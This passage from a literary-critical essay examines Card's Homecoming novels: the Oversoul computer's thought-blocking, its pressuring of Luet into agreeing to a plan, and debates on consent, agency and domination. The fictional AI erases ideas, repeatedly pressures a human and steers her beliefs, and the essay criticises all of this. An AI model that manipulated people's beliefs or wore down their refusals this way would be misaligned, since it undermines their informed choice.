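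She has an answer but doesn't give it. The Oversoul is using Chveya to get around a refusal, and it chose her because her parents love her. If Chveya is a person in her own right, the Oversoul should have asked whether she wanted to carry its message instead of letting her think she was eavesdropping. The reply also makes Luet's childhood as the Waterseer look worse. Luet didn't complain then because she thought a goddess was speaking to her and didn't know she could object.

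By the end of the quarrel, Luet is in angry tears or close to them. She says she would call the Oversoul a meddlesome old bitch if she didn't know it was a program. It isn't offended, and asks her to take the long view. She replies that its view is so long that it hardly notices how it ruins "the lives of little mayflies like us." It asks whether her life has been so terrible. She says only that her life hasn't gone as expected, and tells the Oversoul to shut up.

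### The children wake

Luet and Nafai do carry out the plan, though the quarrel apparently took time to settle, since Barnes & Noble's listing shows later chapters titled "Secrets" and "Persuasion". According to *Book 18* (2010), a reader's review of the novel, they keep many of the children awake and train them so they will be ready to stand against Elemak.

Then an alarm set in advance wakes everyone. According to the publisher's description, both factions secretly planned to wake early and win over the children, so Elemak's side may have set the alarm. If so, the Oversoul was right to expect trouble from him on the voyage, and Luet had less reason to hope that the party might stay together.

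Sources differ on how long the children had been awake when the violence broke out. *Book 18* says they had at least ten years of growth and education, but Publishers Weekly places the violence midway through the voyage. If the voyage takes the ten years Luet expects, Dza would be only about thirteen at its midpoint. The reviewer for *Book 18* may be remembering the plan instead of what happened.

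Elemak, furious, takes over the ship and ties Nafai up, as Nephi's brothers tie up Nephi at sea in the Book of Mormon. When one of the teenagers asks the Oversoul why no adult will stand up to Elemak, it explains, according to TV Tropes, that they don't dare while he is holding their children. So Chveya stands up to him. Nola Tillman, who had read the novel at least five times, admired her for this in a 2023 Goodreads review. Tillman was less comfortable with the parents' silence, since this group of all people should have thought about where passivity leads. *Book 18* adds that Zdorab, who usually stays out of arguments, finally acts to protect the children.

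The rebellion fails because Nafai still has the powers the Oversoul gave him, and because nobody can go anywhere in deep space. Elemak gives way and everyone returns to sleep. After they land, the two sides live apart, Nafai's among the angels and Elemak's among the diggers. When Volemak dies, Nafai's people move north and found their own nation, and the descendants of the two brothers fight each other for centuries.

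The split fits both the Oversoul's prediction that one would happen and Luet's prediction that the Oversoul's plan would cause it. Elemak had been trying to kill Nafai for years before anyone thought of waking children, so a split was already likely. But the plan gave Elemak a grievance that even a peaceful man would share, since his own children had missed years of schooling that he never knew was available. It also left children awake and within his reach on a sealed ship.

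Chveya's courage is the best evidence that the plan did some good. The Oversoul wanted older children because they would be strong enough to fight, but Chveya, who counted for nothing in its comparison of the two sides, helped by speaking up.

Kirkus Reviews traces the trouble during and after the voyage to a different decision, Nafai's refusal to kill Elemak. This explanation is uncomfortable because it means the sleeping parents suffer for his mercy. Nafai killed a helpless man when the Oversoul urged him to, and he has good reason not to do it again. But if sparing Elemak meant that other people would lose years with their children, they were surely entitled to know.

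### Whether Luet consented

Someone consents when she knows what she is agreeing to and could refuse. Luet certainly knows what she is agreeing to. She describes the plan's effects on other people much better than the Oversoul does, and she has to trust only its forecast of what Elemak will do.

It is harder to say whether Luet could refuse. The Oversoul never threatens her, and she has already turned it down more than once. There is also nothing wrong with arguing for a long time. People often refuse something, hear more about it and change their minds, and we don't call the result forced. If the Oversoul's count of fighting men had finally convinced her that her family would otherwise die, her agreement would be worth something, even if she gave it late at night.

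But she isn't arguing with another person. The Oversoul hears her thoughts, so she can't think the plan over in private, and she can't move out of range of its voice. It can also raise the subject again whenever it likes. Suppose she is 95 per cent certain to refuse on any one night, and it asks her every night without offering a single new reason. The chance that she is still refusing after two weeks is

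$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49,$$

so she has probably given in. Each refusal lasts only until the next evening, whereas one agreement will commit her for ten years once the ship has left.

The best evidence is Luet's reasoning as she lies in bed at the end of the chapter. She remembers that Hushidh saw her cut off from the others. She decides that she must already unconsciously intend to obey, and so "might as well give up and do it consciously."

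This is a bad argument. Hushidh saw that a tie had weakened, but she says she can't read minds. Keeping a frightening secret from her sister might by itself have weakened the tie, and the Oversoul gave Luet that secret. Even if Luet feels drawn towards obeying, she hasn't obeyed yet, and she can notice the impulse and still refuse.

Luet also doesn't come up with this argument alone. Hushidh describes the missing cord as a warning and tells her sister not to go through with whatever she is planning. The Oversoul then tells Luet that the warning proves she has already decided. Luet goes to bed believing this about herself, though she heard it from the Oversoul, which wanted her to give in.

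Luet's agreement that night is closer to giving in to end the pressure than to consent. She may have found better reasons in the weeks before launch, and Nafai may have too, since he had been refusing to listen and somebody must have changed his mind. But in the plan as Luet describes it, the other parents would be asleep and know nothing, and a child of eight can't grasp what ten years without her mother would mean.

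Luet doesn't think she has been persuaded either. Her last thought in the chapter is that if she does this, her sister, Rasa and Shedemei will hate her for the rest of her life, and that she will "absolutely, completely deserve their hatred."

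## Why the Oversoul needs human help, and whether it gets its answer

The Oversoul goes to so much trouble over Luet because it needs her. It can make a robber forget a robbery, but it can't carry a part from one starship to another, and it can't reach Earth unless somebody takes it. According to the blurb in Wonder Book's listing, it "must have human help to make that journey." It needs help partly for practical reasons and partly because of its programming. Whether it also has a moral reason to ask is less clear.

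### Hands, a ship and forgotten knowledge

None of the six starships at Vusadka is in full working order. In Macmillan's extract from *Earthfall* (1995), adults and children hurry between the ships taking out parts that still work, while Nafai and Issib deal with the life-support computers. The launch has to wait until Rasa and Hushidh, the last two women to get pregnant, have given birth, because the chemicals and cold that will keep the travellers asleep on the voyage could badly harm an embryo.

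The founders gave the Oversoul equipment that repairs itself but no machines to do this work. They were keeping the ships for people. "Someday our descendants may want these ships," they said, and they presumably pictured those descendants deciding to leave and doing the work themselves.

Power over thoughts is also a poor substitute for hands. Taking a thought away is enough to stop someone from inventing a wagon, but building a starship requires people to keep their minds on the job. Suppose that the ship has 2,000 connections that must all hold, and that a resentful worker gets one in a thousand wrong. The chance of a sound ship is then

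$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14.$$

A worker who cares, and makes only one mistake in a hundred thousand, has a 98 per cent chance of success. The Oversoul can pass on some skills, as it did with archery, but it also needs people who want the ship to fly.

The humans also have to understand the ship, and the Oversoul has spent forty million years preventing that. In *The Ships of Earth* (1994), Shedemei complains that the Oversoul chose her to revive Earth's plants and animals only "because all the others are so deeply ignorant of it." Her complaint would apply even better to spaceflight, because the Oversoul itself kept everyone ignorant of it. To get to Earth, it has to undo that ignorance in a few chosen people, and according to the jacket text at Open Library, it can't guarantee they will use the knowledge only as it intends. Elemak shows this when he takes over the ship in mid-voyage.

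Shedemei's large cargo of seeds also shows that the mission is about more than repairing the Oversoul, which wouldn't require them. According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul's main goal is to find the Keeper of Earth, and returning humanity to Earth is secondary. The travellers may not have shared these priorities. Watching the work at Vusadka, Hushidh wonders what Earth means to any of them when Harmony is their home, and the only reason she can find for going is that the Oversoul has chosen them.

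### A guardian with one command

The founders gave the Oversoul "one overriding command", in the words of Little, Brown's blurb, to guard the people of Harmony. The command doesn't help it much when its means of obeying wear out. A human guardian might then try another method, such as telling people what it had hidden from them and letting them argue about wagons while there was still time, but the Oversoul looks for somebody who can tell it what to do.

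Sources differ on what the Oversoul wants from the Keeper. According to the publisher's summary that CBHD reprints, only the Keeper can repair the Oversoul's damaged programming and allow it to return to Harmony. According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul is looking for instructions. Repairs would restore its old power over people's thoughts, but instructions may be something it doesn't expect, including an order to stop.

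According to Kirkus Reviews, the Oversoul also reasons that a new civilisation must have arisen on Earth by now. This is a sensible guess after forty million years, and it is partly right, because the diggers and the angels are both intelligent. But neither species can repair a computer, so if the Oversoul was hoping to find engineers, the mission had already failed when the ship landed. Five hundred years later, people on Earth still write on wax tablets and fight with swords set with stones.

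Smith thinks the Oversoul holds back and asks for help out of respect for human freedom, but the pattern of its requests fits practical need better. It removes a trader's idea of a cart without asking, and it gets Elemak out of Basilica by changing his circumstances. It argues and persuades when it needs someone's judgement for years, as with Nafai and Luet. Even then, the request can come as an unwanted dream. Shedemei says of hers, "I didn't ask for it," and Rasa replies that none of them did.

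The Oversoul may still care about consent, since a person can ask permission both because it is right and because there is no other way to get the thing done. But its respect for consent is never tested, because it asks most carefully where force would be useless. Hushidh sees how much it depends on people when she thinks that Nafai leads because he has the Oversoul on his side, then corrects this to "because the Oversoul had Nafai on her side."

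### The place it could not think about

In *The Ships of Earth*, the Oversoul turns out to need people for a reason it couldn't have identified itself. Its own blocks keep it from thinking about Vusadka, where the ships stand and where it has been for forty million years, so it can't find the place towards which it has led sixteen people across a desert.

A loop of this kind works roughly as follows. The Oversoul searches its records for the starships, and the search reaches the landing site. A routine that guards the site detects a forbidden subject and deletes the result and any record of the search. The Oversoul then starts again because it has no sign that it has already looked. It could go on like this for years without noticing a failure, because each search seems to be its first.

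The founders probably kept the ships' location from the Oversoul on purpose, so that an ambitious prince with the Index couldn't get it out of the computer. They may also have been wary of a guardian that could arrange to leave. But they made no exception for a time when the Oversoul itself would need a ship.

Zdorab and Issib use the Index to get around the loops. Zdorab finds back doors, which are ways to reach information without triggering the routine that hides it. Suppose, for example, that asking where the ships are starts the loop. Zdorab could instead ask for every place where anyone has camped or hunted in the past million years, and mark them all on a map. Nothing on that list is forbidden, but the map would have a gap that no mountain or desert explained. Zdorab could see the gap even if the Oversoul, which had supplied every point around it, could not.

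Issib had found the blocks in his own mind through his studies, so he had some practice. He and Nafai could also compare notes, while the Oversoul had nobody to compare notes with because it had made everyone on the planet forget the same things it forgot. Only people who had broken through its blocks could tell it that it was blocked. If it had succeeded in stopping the two boys from thinking about wagons, it might never have found the ships.

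The discovery should also have made the travellers more careful about trusting the Oversoul. It had been sincere about Vusadka but unaware that it was missing something enormous, and it might be missing other things. Yet in *Earthfall* it tells Luet what is in her heart, and what Elemak will do over the next ten years, without expressing doubt.

### Through the barrier

The founders' two orders about the ships were bound to conflict. They wanted the ships kept for their descendants, but they also had the Oversoul keep those descendants away, so anyone determined to reach the ships would have to get past the Oversoul.

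Nafai has to deal with two kinds of protection around the ships. The Oversoul turns people's minds away from the place, but he has been resisting that sort of interference since he was fourteen. A stasis field also surrounds the ships and keeps out dust, rain and direct sunlight. The founders removed all the oxygen from the air inside because oxygen corrodes metal, and a person breathing that air loses consciousness in well under a minute. Getting through the field is therefore not enough, and somebody has to open the place up. By the beginning of *Earthfall*, the field is gone and children are running about where it stood.

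This is not a very good way to choose who should have starships. It lets in people who can hold on to a forbidden thought, and Moozh had been doing that for years before he took Basilica. The founders presumably assumed that nobody could do so while the Oversoul was healthy. There was less protection against a clever conqueror during its decline, and much of that protection came from distance and luck.

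### The cloak and the second choice

Once Nafai is inside, the Oversoul offers him the cloak of the starmaster, which in effect makes him the ship's captain. According to TV Tropes, the wearer can talk to the Oversoul at any time, operate the old machines, heal quickly, live much longer than other people, and throw bolts of electricity strong enough to stun or kill. After the ambush with the bows, Nafai stands up in front of the other adults, lets them watch his wounds close, and then uses a bolt on Elemak.

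The cloak also lets him see into other people's hearts. Smith describes Nafai weeping when he realises how much pain the women have felt because their husbands treated them as less than full friends and partners, which he had missed in years of living with them. Until then, only the Oversoul and, in part, Hushidh had this kind of knowledge. On Goodreads in 2016, the novelist Zoe Cannon leaned towards reading the cloak as a symbol of mystical union with God, and also liked that the Oversoul still comes across as a very powerful computer. Both impressions are fair, because the cloak is a machine that does for Nafai what a mystic hopes prayer will do.

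If Nafai had refused, the Oversoul would have offered the cloak to Shedemei. This seems to make his choice freer, because he can refuse without condemning a planet. He is also in his early twenties by now, has children, and can judge the Oversoul much better than he could when it urged him to kill Gaballufix.

But having Shedemei as a substitute relieves the pressure on Nafai only if he knows about her. If he thinks he is the only candidate, he will feel that Harmony depends on his answer. Even a well-informed refusal would have changed only who wore the cloak. The party would still have gone to Earth with the same unwilling people aboard, and Nafai would have had to go with them.

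Nafai also has strong reasons to accept the cloak that have little to do with the mission. His brother Elemak wants to kill him, and the cloak would protect him and his family. If he refuses, Shedemei, who never agreed to come, will have to keep Elemak in order. The offer partly meets the test for consent, since Nafai knows roughly what the Oversoul wants and the Oversoul has a plan in case he refuses. It falls short because the Oversoul spent years arranging a situation in which refusing would be so unattractive.

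Shedemei might have been the better first choice. Elemak's quarrel is with Nafai, the younger brother who took his place, while Shedemei belongs to neither side of the family and doesn't want to rule anyone. Nafai eventually comes to the same conclusion and gives her the cloak on Earth. TV Tropes describes this as a move to prevent all-out war between his followers and Elemak's side, now allied with the diggers. His ability to give up the cloak is the best evidence that he wasn't simply its captive, though by then the Oversoul had reached Earth and no longer needed him to get there.

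### Dreams from somewhere else

The Keeper of Earth has been sending dreams of giant rats and batlike creatures to Harmony since before the party left. The Oversoul can watch these dreams in people's minds, but it doesn't know what they mean or why the Keeper sends them. Much like its own worshippers, it is trying to understand messages from a power it can't see.

The dreams also arrive faster than light, which no machine on Harmony can do. This was an early hint that the Keeper might not be a machine, but reviewers were slow to notice it. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *The Ships of Earth*, calls the sender "another computer on distant Earth". Its review of *Earthfall* a year later has "an Oversoul-like Keeper" ruling the planet. Kirkus doesn't describe the Keeper as a sort of planetary consciousness until its review of *Earthborn*. The Oversoul seems to have made a similar mistake. Its builders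 had modelled it on the Keeper, so it went to Earth expecting to find something like itself.

The original Oversoul stays at Vusadka, still running down, while a complete copy travels in the ship's computers. According to the Goodreads blurb for *Earthfall*, only Nafai really understands what this will mean for the party's plans. With the copy aboard, Elemak and the others who hate the Oversoul haven't left it behind. The copy presumably has the original's faults, which could be useful, because if the Keeper repaired the copy, somebody could send the corrected version home.

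### Five hundred years of watching

After Nafai gives Shedemei the cloak, she returns to the orbiting ship to tend the Earth like a garden. Zdorab goes with her. Suspended animation keeps him alive long after the rest of the party have died, but without a cloak he eventually dies too. The people on the surface turn Shedemei into a legend, the One Who Was Never Buried.

The Oversoul keeps searching by satellite for the Keeper's location but finds only signs of its influence, and the Keeper doesn't seem to have a location. Shedemei gets further when the Keeper starts sending her dreams again and she goes down to help. In CBHD's summary, she hopes to find the Keeper by serving it, the same way she once looked for the Oversoul.

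Shedemei lives among Nafai's descendants under her own name, and nearly everyone assumes that her parents named her after the legend. According to TV Tropes, one elderly digger woman works out who she is, and Shedemei has to be evasive because she can't trust the woman to keep the secret. One chapter of *Earthborn* (1995) is titled "Rasaro's School". In the novel's language, *ro* means "teacher", so Shedemei has evidently named her school after Rasa, the old teacher who brought her on the journey.

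The opening chapter, in Barnes & Noble's extract, shows how little the Keeper resembles the Oversoul that guarded Harmony. Seven-year-old Akma is a slave in the maize fields. His father, Akmaro, a former priest, taught his followers that the Keeper wants humans, diggers and angels to live as equals. When an army of diggers came, Akmaro wouldn't let his followers fight. An old man drops dead at his work, and the taskmaster beats his widow for stopping to weep. Akma concludes that the Keeper is "a poor excuse for a god" if it can't save its worshippers from this.

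On Harmony, Rasa assumed that the Oversoul would make any approaching robbers forget their plans, but the Keeper doesn't make the taskmasters forget anything. The Keeper's followers also treat knowledge differently from the Oversoul, which kept whole subjects out of the planet's libraries. Akmaro, one of those followers, broke his vows as a priest by teaching everyone, including peasants, to read and write. His enemy's son calls this the most terrible thing Akmaro did.

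Akma grows up to lead a movement to oppress the diggers, a story Card took from the Book of Mormon. Shedemei confronts him and his friends in her cloak, much as an angel confronts their counterparts in the scripture, so the Keeper too works through a human being. The Keeper then puts Akma into a coma in which he feels all the pain he has caused, one victim at a time. The Oversoul can tell Shedemei only that he is alive and seems, from his brainwaves, to be screaming.

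The Oversoul's blocks leave people knowing less than before, whereas the Keeper lets Akma act, then makes him understand what he did and leaves him with a choice. Publishers Weekly, which found *Earthborn* mildly disappointing, called this part "a joy to read." But the people Akma harmed had to suffer first, and feeling other people's agony in a coma is much more violent than losing an idea about wagons. Luet once complained that the Oversoul took such a long view that it overlooked the lives it ruined. Frank R., reviewing the novel on Goodreads in 2025, makes nearly the same complaint about the Keeper, writing that it seems to find a few million murdered people acceptable in the grand scheme.

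### What the Keeper is, and what it answers

Card never says outright that the Keeper is God, but TV Tropes gives some reasons why most readers think so. The Keeper sent a digger girl an image of Nafai's face a thousand years before he was born, and used a sudden ice age to drive most of humanity off the planet. A very good computer might have started the ice age, but it could hardly have predicted a particular man's face a thousand years and some forty generations in advance.

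When the Oversoul finally speaks to the Keeper, it asks what to do about Harmony. TV Tropes paraphrases the answer as "let Harmony do what they will." The people there will either find their own way back to Earth or destroy themselves, and the Oversoul has already done all it could and more.

The Oversoul learns that its duty had an end. The founders must have thought so too, since they designed it to last for a fixed time, but the one command they gave it included no way to recognise that end. Card had already written about guardians who give up their power. In *The Worthing Saga* (1990), as Smith describes it, godlike protectors shield people from pain and erase their memories of death, until they decide that this takes the meaning out of life and stop. They reach that decision themselves, whereas the Oversoul has to travel to another star to learn from someone else that its duty is over.

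The reply is easier to defend than it looks. People on Harmony were no better after forty million years of protection than when they arrived, so there was little reason to expect another twenty million to improve them. The Oversoul was also going to fail whatever anyone decided. And people from another colony had returned to Earth before Nafai's party, which shows that returning was possible. However, Smith identifies these earlier arrivals with the Jaredites of the Book of Mormon, who wipe themselves out in a civil war, so their example is not entirely comforting.

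It is harder to defend as a way to treat the people of Harmony. They would face the old dangers without the laws or habits they might have developed if they had been allowed to think about those dangers. A responsible guardian would at least tell them, before leaving, what it had been hiding and why. Letting people do what they will means more if they know they have been living under a ban.

### Too late to matter?

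The answer also comes very late. Luet thinks of the voyage as a hundred years in one place and ten in another, and relativity could make both figures right. On a ship travelling at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, time passes more slowly by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.995^2}} \approx 10,$$

so ten years would go by on board while a hundred went by on Harmony. If that is what Card had in mind, Earth is about a hundred light years away, and a probe with the Keeper's answer would need at least another century to get back. The outward journey, the five hundred years of watching and the return come to about 700 years. The Oversoul had expected catastrophic war *within* a thousand. The message might reach a planet that still had three centuries left, or one where the war was already over.

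An offer of repairs would have been worthless in the second case. "Let them do what they will" is one of the few answers that would still be useful after such a delay, but it also makes the delay hard to understand. The Keeper could send dreams to people on Harmony from the beginning. In the final dream, the Keeper has Shedemei send a probe back. Nola Tillman's 2023 Goodreads review of *Earthborn* asks why Nafai or Luet couldn't have had that dream "and be done with it."

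Perhaps the Keeper wanted people back on Earth more than it wanted to settle the question of Harmony. If the Keeper had answered at once, the Oversoul would have had no reason to send anyone. In that case the Keeper got its colonists by leaving the Oversoul in ignorance, just as the Oversoul had got Moozh to Basilica by letting him misunderstand what it wanted. Or the Oversoul may have been unable to understand the answer until it had watched the Keeper deal with people like Akma for several centuries. This explanation is kinder to the Keeper, but a computer that had already watched people for forty million years should have learned faster.

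Goodreads reviewers disagree about whether the book answers the question. Jenny H complained in 2014 that the travellers forget about "the poor old Oversoul back on Harmony" and that "We never do find out" how anyone solved its problem. Phil (2022) found a resolution but said it took up about a paragraph. Both complaints make sense if the book resolves the plot of five novels so briefly that readers can miss it. Krista (2020) and Jeff Koeppen (2024) also felt that Card had brushed the original mission aside, and Koeppen had expected something like a software update.

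Readers can fairly complain that Card leaves what happens on Harmony afterwards unresolved. The copy in orbit has its answer, but only the original at Vusadka still has people to guard. Card doesn't show whether the original obeys the message when it arrives, or still works well enough to understand it. He also doesn't show the people of Harmony learning that their goddess was a computer, or that a few of their neighbours once left for Earth to ask what should become of them.

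Phil also asks why an all-powerful Keeper would need an Oversoul. That objection is weaker, since the settlers built the Oversoul and the Keeper had no need of it. The settlers only partly understood the Keeper they were copying, and they gave the Oversoul its power to reach into minds but not its willingness to let people make mistakes. Zach, who reviewed the book in 2009, objects that Card never explains how the dreams travel faster than light. He is right, and the omission bothers readers who took the first four books as science fiction more than those who had already decided that the Keeper was God. Erica (2012) had guessed this from the earlier volumes, but found the revelation disappointingly brief and missed the original characters.

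The ending is less unpopular than the angriest reviews suggest. On Goodreads, 17 per cent of those who rated *Earthborn* gave it one or two stars, compared with 11 per cent for *The Ships of Earth*, and the average rating falls only from about 3.6 to 3.4. Many of the complaints are about the absence of Nafai and Luet, who are long dead by then. Martin Gaede, one of the more satisfied readers, wrote in 2026 that the novel raises the question of what remains when "inherited systems begin to fade." That describes Harmony's situation well, though Card works out his answer on Earth.

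## Whether the Oversoul leaves people free

When the Keeper tells the Oversoul to let the people of Harmony do what they will, it implies that the Oversoul hasn't been letting them. Smith, however, thinks the Oversoul and the Keeper both hold back so as never to interfere with freedom or moral responsibility, and that in Card's novels humanity must always choose its destiny "without coercion or external manipulation of any kind." But Collings (1996), an equally sympathetic critic, says in his plot summary in *Orson Scott Card: An Approach to Mythopoeic Fiction* that the Oversoul "manipulates" Nafai's family into leaving Basilica.

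The reviewer at IGC Publishing takes a middle position, finding that the first novel raises the question of free will without settling it. The Oversoul claims that it leaves free will alone and restricts only the damage people can do, to which the reviewer responds, "Is this free will?" The reviewer also wonders whether conduct is right because the Oversoul demands it, or whether the Oversoul demands it because it is right. Socrates asks much the same about the gods in Plato's *Euthyphro*. This second question applies better to the Oversoul's commands to Nafai than to its blocks, because a block, such as making someone forget about wagons, gives that person no rule to obey or break.

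### Agency

Latter-day Saints use the word *agency* for the freedom Smith has in mind. *Freedom to Choose* (2011), a chapter in a manual from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, defines agency as the right to choose between good and evil and to act for oneself. Warner's *Agency* (1992), an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mormonism*, uses the word for both people's capacity to act and their accountability for their actions.

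Church members believe that everyone lived as a spirit before birth, and that Satan rebelled during that time and "sought to destroy the agency of man." They also believe that life on earth exists partly to show what people will choose when they are free to choose badly. This gives Smith a strong reason to read the series as he does, because Card put the Oversoul in God's place in the story, and if it destroyed agency it would be doing what Satan tried to do.

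One of the main scriptures on the subject is a sermon by Lehi, the prophet on whom Card modelled Volemak. Lehi says that people have become free "to act for themselves and not to be acted upon." *The Most Mormon Magic System* (Busby, 2021) explains the passage to science fiction readers as meaning that Christ has lifted the immediate penalty for sin, so people can choose now and face judgment at the end.

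This idea of freedom allows limits. The Mormon Transhumanist Association describes agency as the power to act within one's sphere, which grows with obedience and development, and not as an absence of constraint. Warner calls obedience to God the highest expression of freedom. On this view, Nafai doesn't become less free by doing what the Oversoul asks, and an ordinary citizen of Harmony could have real agency within a small sphere. But a person under a block isn't obeying anyone. Warner describes agency as accepting or resisting God's commandments, and the Oversoul never announces that it has forbidden wagons. A block works by taking away a person's awareness of alternatives, and Warner writes, "Without awareness of alternatives an individual could not choose."

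Latter-day Saints are less sure how Satan meant to destroy agency. In *Shards of Combat*, Barlow (2021) says the church has no official answer and traces where the popular ones came from. Most members, he thinks, would say that Satan planned to force everyone to be good. No church leader said so explicitly until 1882, when the church's president, John Taylor, likened Satan's plan to the federal campaign against plural marriage. To help children aged eight to eleven imagine living under Satan's plan, one manual suggests that the teacher spend several minutes telling them exactly where to sit, where to look and when to keep still, a degree of control that nobody on Harmony lives under.

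In a less common view, Satan wanted to free people from responsibility for their actions. Barlow quotes Terryl Givens, a scholar of Latter-day Saint thought, who argues that tampering with the consequences of choices would have been enough, since nobody can choose meaningfully without some idea of what will follow. The Oversoul also leaves people fairly free by this standard. It limits how much harm a robber can do, but he still faces much the same consequences as he would elsewhere, such as getting rich or being shot.

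Barlow then lists some possibilities that have attracted less attention. One is Jerald Izatt's 1994 suggestion that the best way to control people is to limit their information "so that the need to choose never enters their minds." Izatt was writing about Lucifer, but his description fits the Oversoul's blocks uncomfortably well.

### A merchant forgets a wagon

Suppose a merchant in Basilica has a warehouse full of grain when he hears of a famine in a town ten days away. His camels can carry only a tenth of the grain. He begins to picture a box on wheels, but his attention drifts and he forgets the idea, so he sends the camels.

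By the church's definition he still has his agency. He can give the grain away, sell it at a fair price, charge starving people everything they own, or stay at home. The Oversoul hasn't made that choice for him, and he deserves the credit or the blame for it. The block has taken away one good option and may have deprived the town of most of the grain, but he can still be generous or greedy.

A merchant can be responsible for what he does even if a hidden power would have stopped him from doing otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to do something and will interfere only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones seems fully responsible, although Black would have prevented him from doing anything else. Most merchants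 on Harmony are in Jones's position. They never think of a wagon, so the Oversoul leaves them alone, and they load their camels because that is how people move grain. Smith's claim about moral responsibility holds for all of them. It also holds for the merchant who did think of a wagon, as long as nobody blames him for the grain he left behind.

The Oversoul does much worse if freedom also means that others should influence us through our reason. Robert Noggle's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* includes one account of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. If Basilica had banned wagons by law and fined anyone who built one, the merchant could have thought about the fine, the famine and the purpose of the law, and perhaps broken it. A block removes the idea before he can weigh it, along with his memory of having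 had it, so he can't reconsider it later.

Manipulators usually steer their victims towards something, though, whereas here the Oversoul only takes an idea away and lets the merchant reason as he likes about the rest. A fly landing on his nose might have distracted him just as well, but the Oversoul does it because of what he is thinking, and will do it again whenever the thought comes back. If this isn't quite manipulation, it is because a manipulator normally has to work with the victim's mind, through flattery, guilt or fear, and the Oversoul doesn't.

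Taking away a memory does not necessarily violate someone's freedom. Busby discusses a case in *Oathbringer*, a fantasy novel by Brandon Sanderson, another Latter-day Saint. Dalinar, a warlord who has burned a city and accidentally killed his own wife in the fire, seeks forgiveness. A goddess removes his guilt and his memories of his wife, calling it a "careful excision to let you grow." By the time the memories return, he has become a better man, and he refuses the villain's offer to take the blame for what he did. Busby sees the goddess as supporting agency. But Dalinar had asked for help, though not for that kind, and he got his memories back and could judge what she had done, whereas the merchant never asked and his wagon doesn't come back.

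Collings's word is therefore better than Smith's phrase about manipulation, which describes the Keeper's final answer on Harmony well enough but not the forty million years before it.

### A master with no moods

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would worry about the merchant even if the Oversoul had never interfered with him. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not that person ever does. A slave with a kind master is unfree because, even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, the slave depends on him staying kind. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has such power over you.

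Pettit considers interference arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to respect the interests and opinions of the people affected. The founders gave the Oversoul one command, to guard the people of Harmony, and it seems to have kept to that command for longer than any human ruler could. This counts in its favour, but the merchant has no part in enforcing the command. He can't discover that the Oversoul has interfered with him, complain about it or appeal, and Pettit thinks power stays within bounds only if people can contest how others use it. The command is also loose enough to have let the Oversoul breed human beings who could communicate with it, as Kirkus Reviews notes. If the Oversoul decided that Harmony would be safer without grain merchants, the merchant could do nothing about it.

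Card raises a similar question in his novel *Treasure Box*, which England discusses. A very rich man uses his money and connections to get what he wants, probably harming someone who stood in his way, and then wonders, "How much power do you have to have before you're a monster?" England thinks the novel doesn't suggest an answer. Pettit would probably reply that the amount of power matters less than whether anyone can hold you to account for it.

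### In the founders' place

The people who built the Oversoul altered their own genes as well as their descendants', according to IGC Publishing, so they were the first to live under its influence. Kirkus Reviews gives the Oversoul two purposes, preventing war and ensuring the colony's survival. The builders had just lost Earth, so these must have looked like the same thing to them. They gave up a fairly short list of inventions, but they could still marry, trade, pray, quarrel, study genetics and even commit robbery.

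They had good reason to be afraid even if another world-ending war was very unlikely. Suppose the chance of one was only one in ten thousand per century. Over the twenty million years for which they designed the Oversoul, the chance of avoiding it altogether would be

$$0.9999^{200{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about one in 500 million.

The Oversoul also protects the merchant from other masters. Without it, an empire with guns and wagons might have taken Basilica long ago, and its governor would have interfered in his daily life far more than the Oversoul does by blocking a few ideas. Pettit accepts that people need a strong state for this reason, to stop private citizens from dominating each other, but he adds that the citizens have to control the state.

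It isn't clear that the Oversoul is being paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent, but the Oversoul stops this merchant for the sake of people in other cities, not because his wagon endangers him. The blurb in the Cincinnati library's listing of *The Memory of Earth* describes the Oversoul as protecting people "most of all, from themselves", which is fair if it means humanity as a whole.

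John Stuart Mill, the best-known critic of paternalism, accepted that kind of reason in *On Liberty* (1859), where he allows society to restrict people to prevent harm to others. He would still have rejected the block. Mill argues against banning the sale of poisons because people buy them for useful purposes as well as for murder, and a ban would stop the innocent buyers too. He prefers a warning label and a register of who bought what. Wagons also have both useful and harmful uses. Mill also wanted complete liberty in the "inward domain of consciousness", and the Oversoul interferes with the merchant's thoughts before he builds anything.

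### A million generations later

The founders' agreement shows that sensible people could accept the Oversoul. It is a much weaker reason to think the merchant must accept it, since he was born more than a million generations later.

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that every law should lapse after nineteen years, when most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead. By that rule the people of Harmony should have had more than two million chances to renew or drop the founders' decision. Madison replied that later generations often benefit from what earlier ones did and owe something in return, and that we can infer people's assent to an old law if they don't object to it. His first point helps the Oversoul's case, because the merchant does benefit from living on a habitable planet. But we can't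 infer people's assent to a rule from their silence if the rule stops them from thinking about it.

An example in Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) is closer to what the founders did. A man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, he isn't dominating the man, because the man set up the arrangement and can end it tomorrow. The founders may have seen themselves the same way. Their descendants can't end the arrangement, because they don't know that anything is being kept from them.

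The merchant can be grateful for his life and still object to the block. Someone might argue that he can hardly complain about a plan that gave him a life worth living, since without the Oversoul either the colony would have died out or different people would have met and had different children. *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (Kavka, 1982) describes a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man will pay them for a slave. The child may be glad to be alive and still has every right to object to being a slave. The same reasoning applies to the merchant, though his position is far better than the child's.

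The danger itself is a better justification than consent. We let people override consent in an emergency, as when a stranger pulls someone out of the path of a runaway horse, but emergencies end. The founders' emergency lasts for twenty million years only if the risk never falls. Suppose instead that the risk was terrible at the start, one in ten in the first century, and that people then halved it every century by learning from their close calls. Their chance of surviving for good would be

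$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{40}\right)\cdots \approx 0.81.$$

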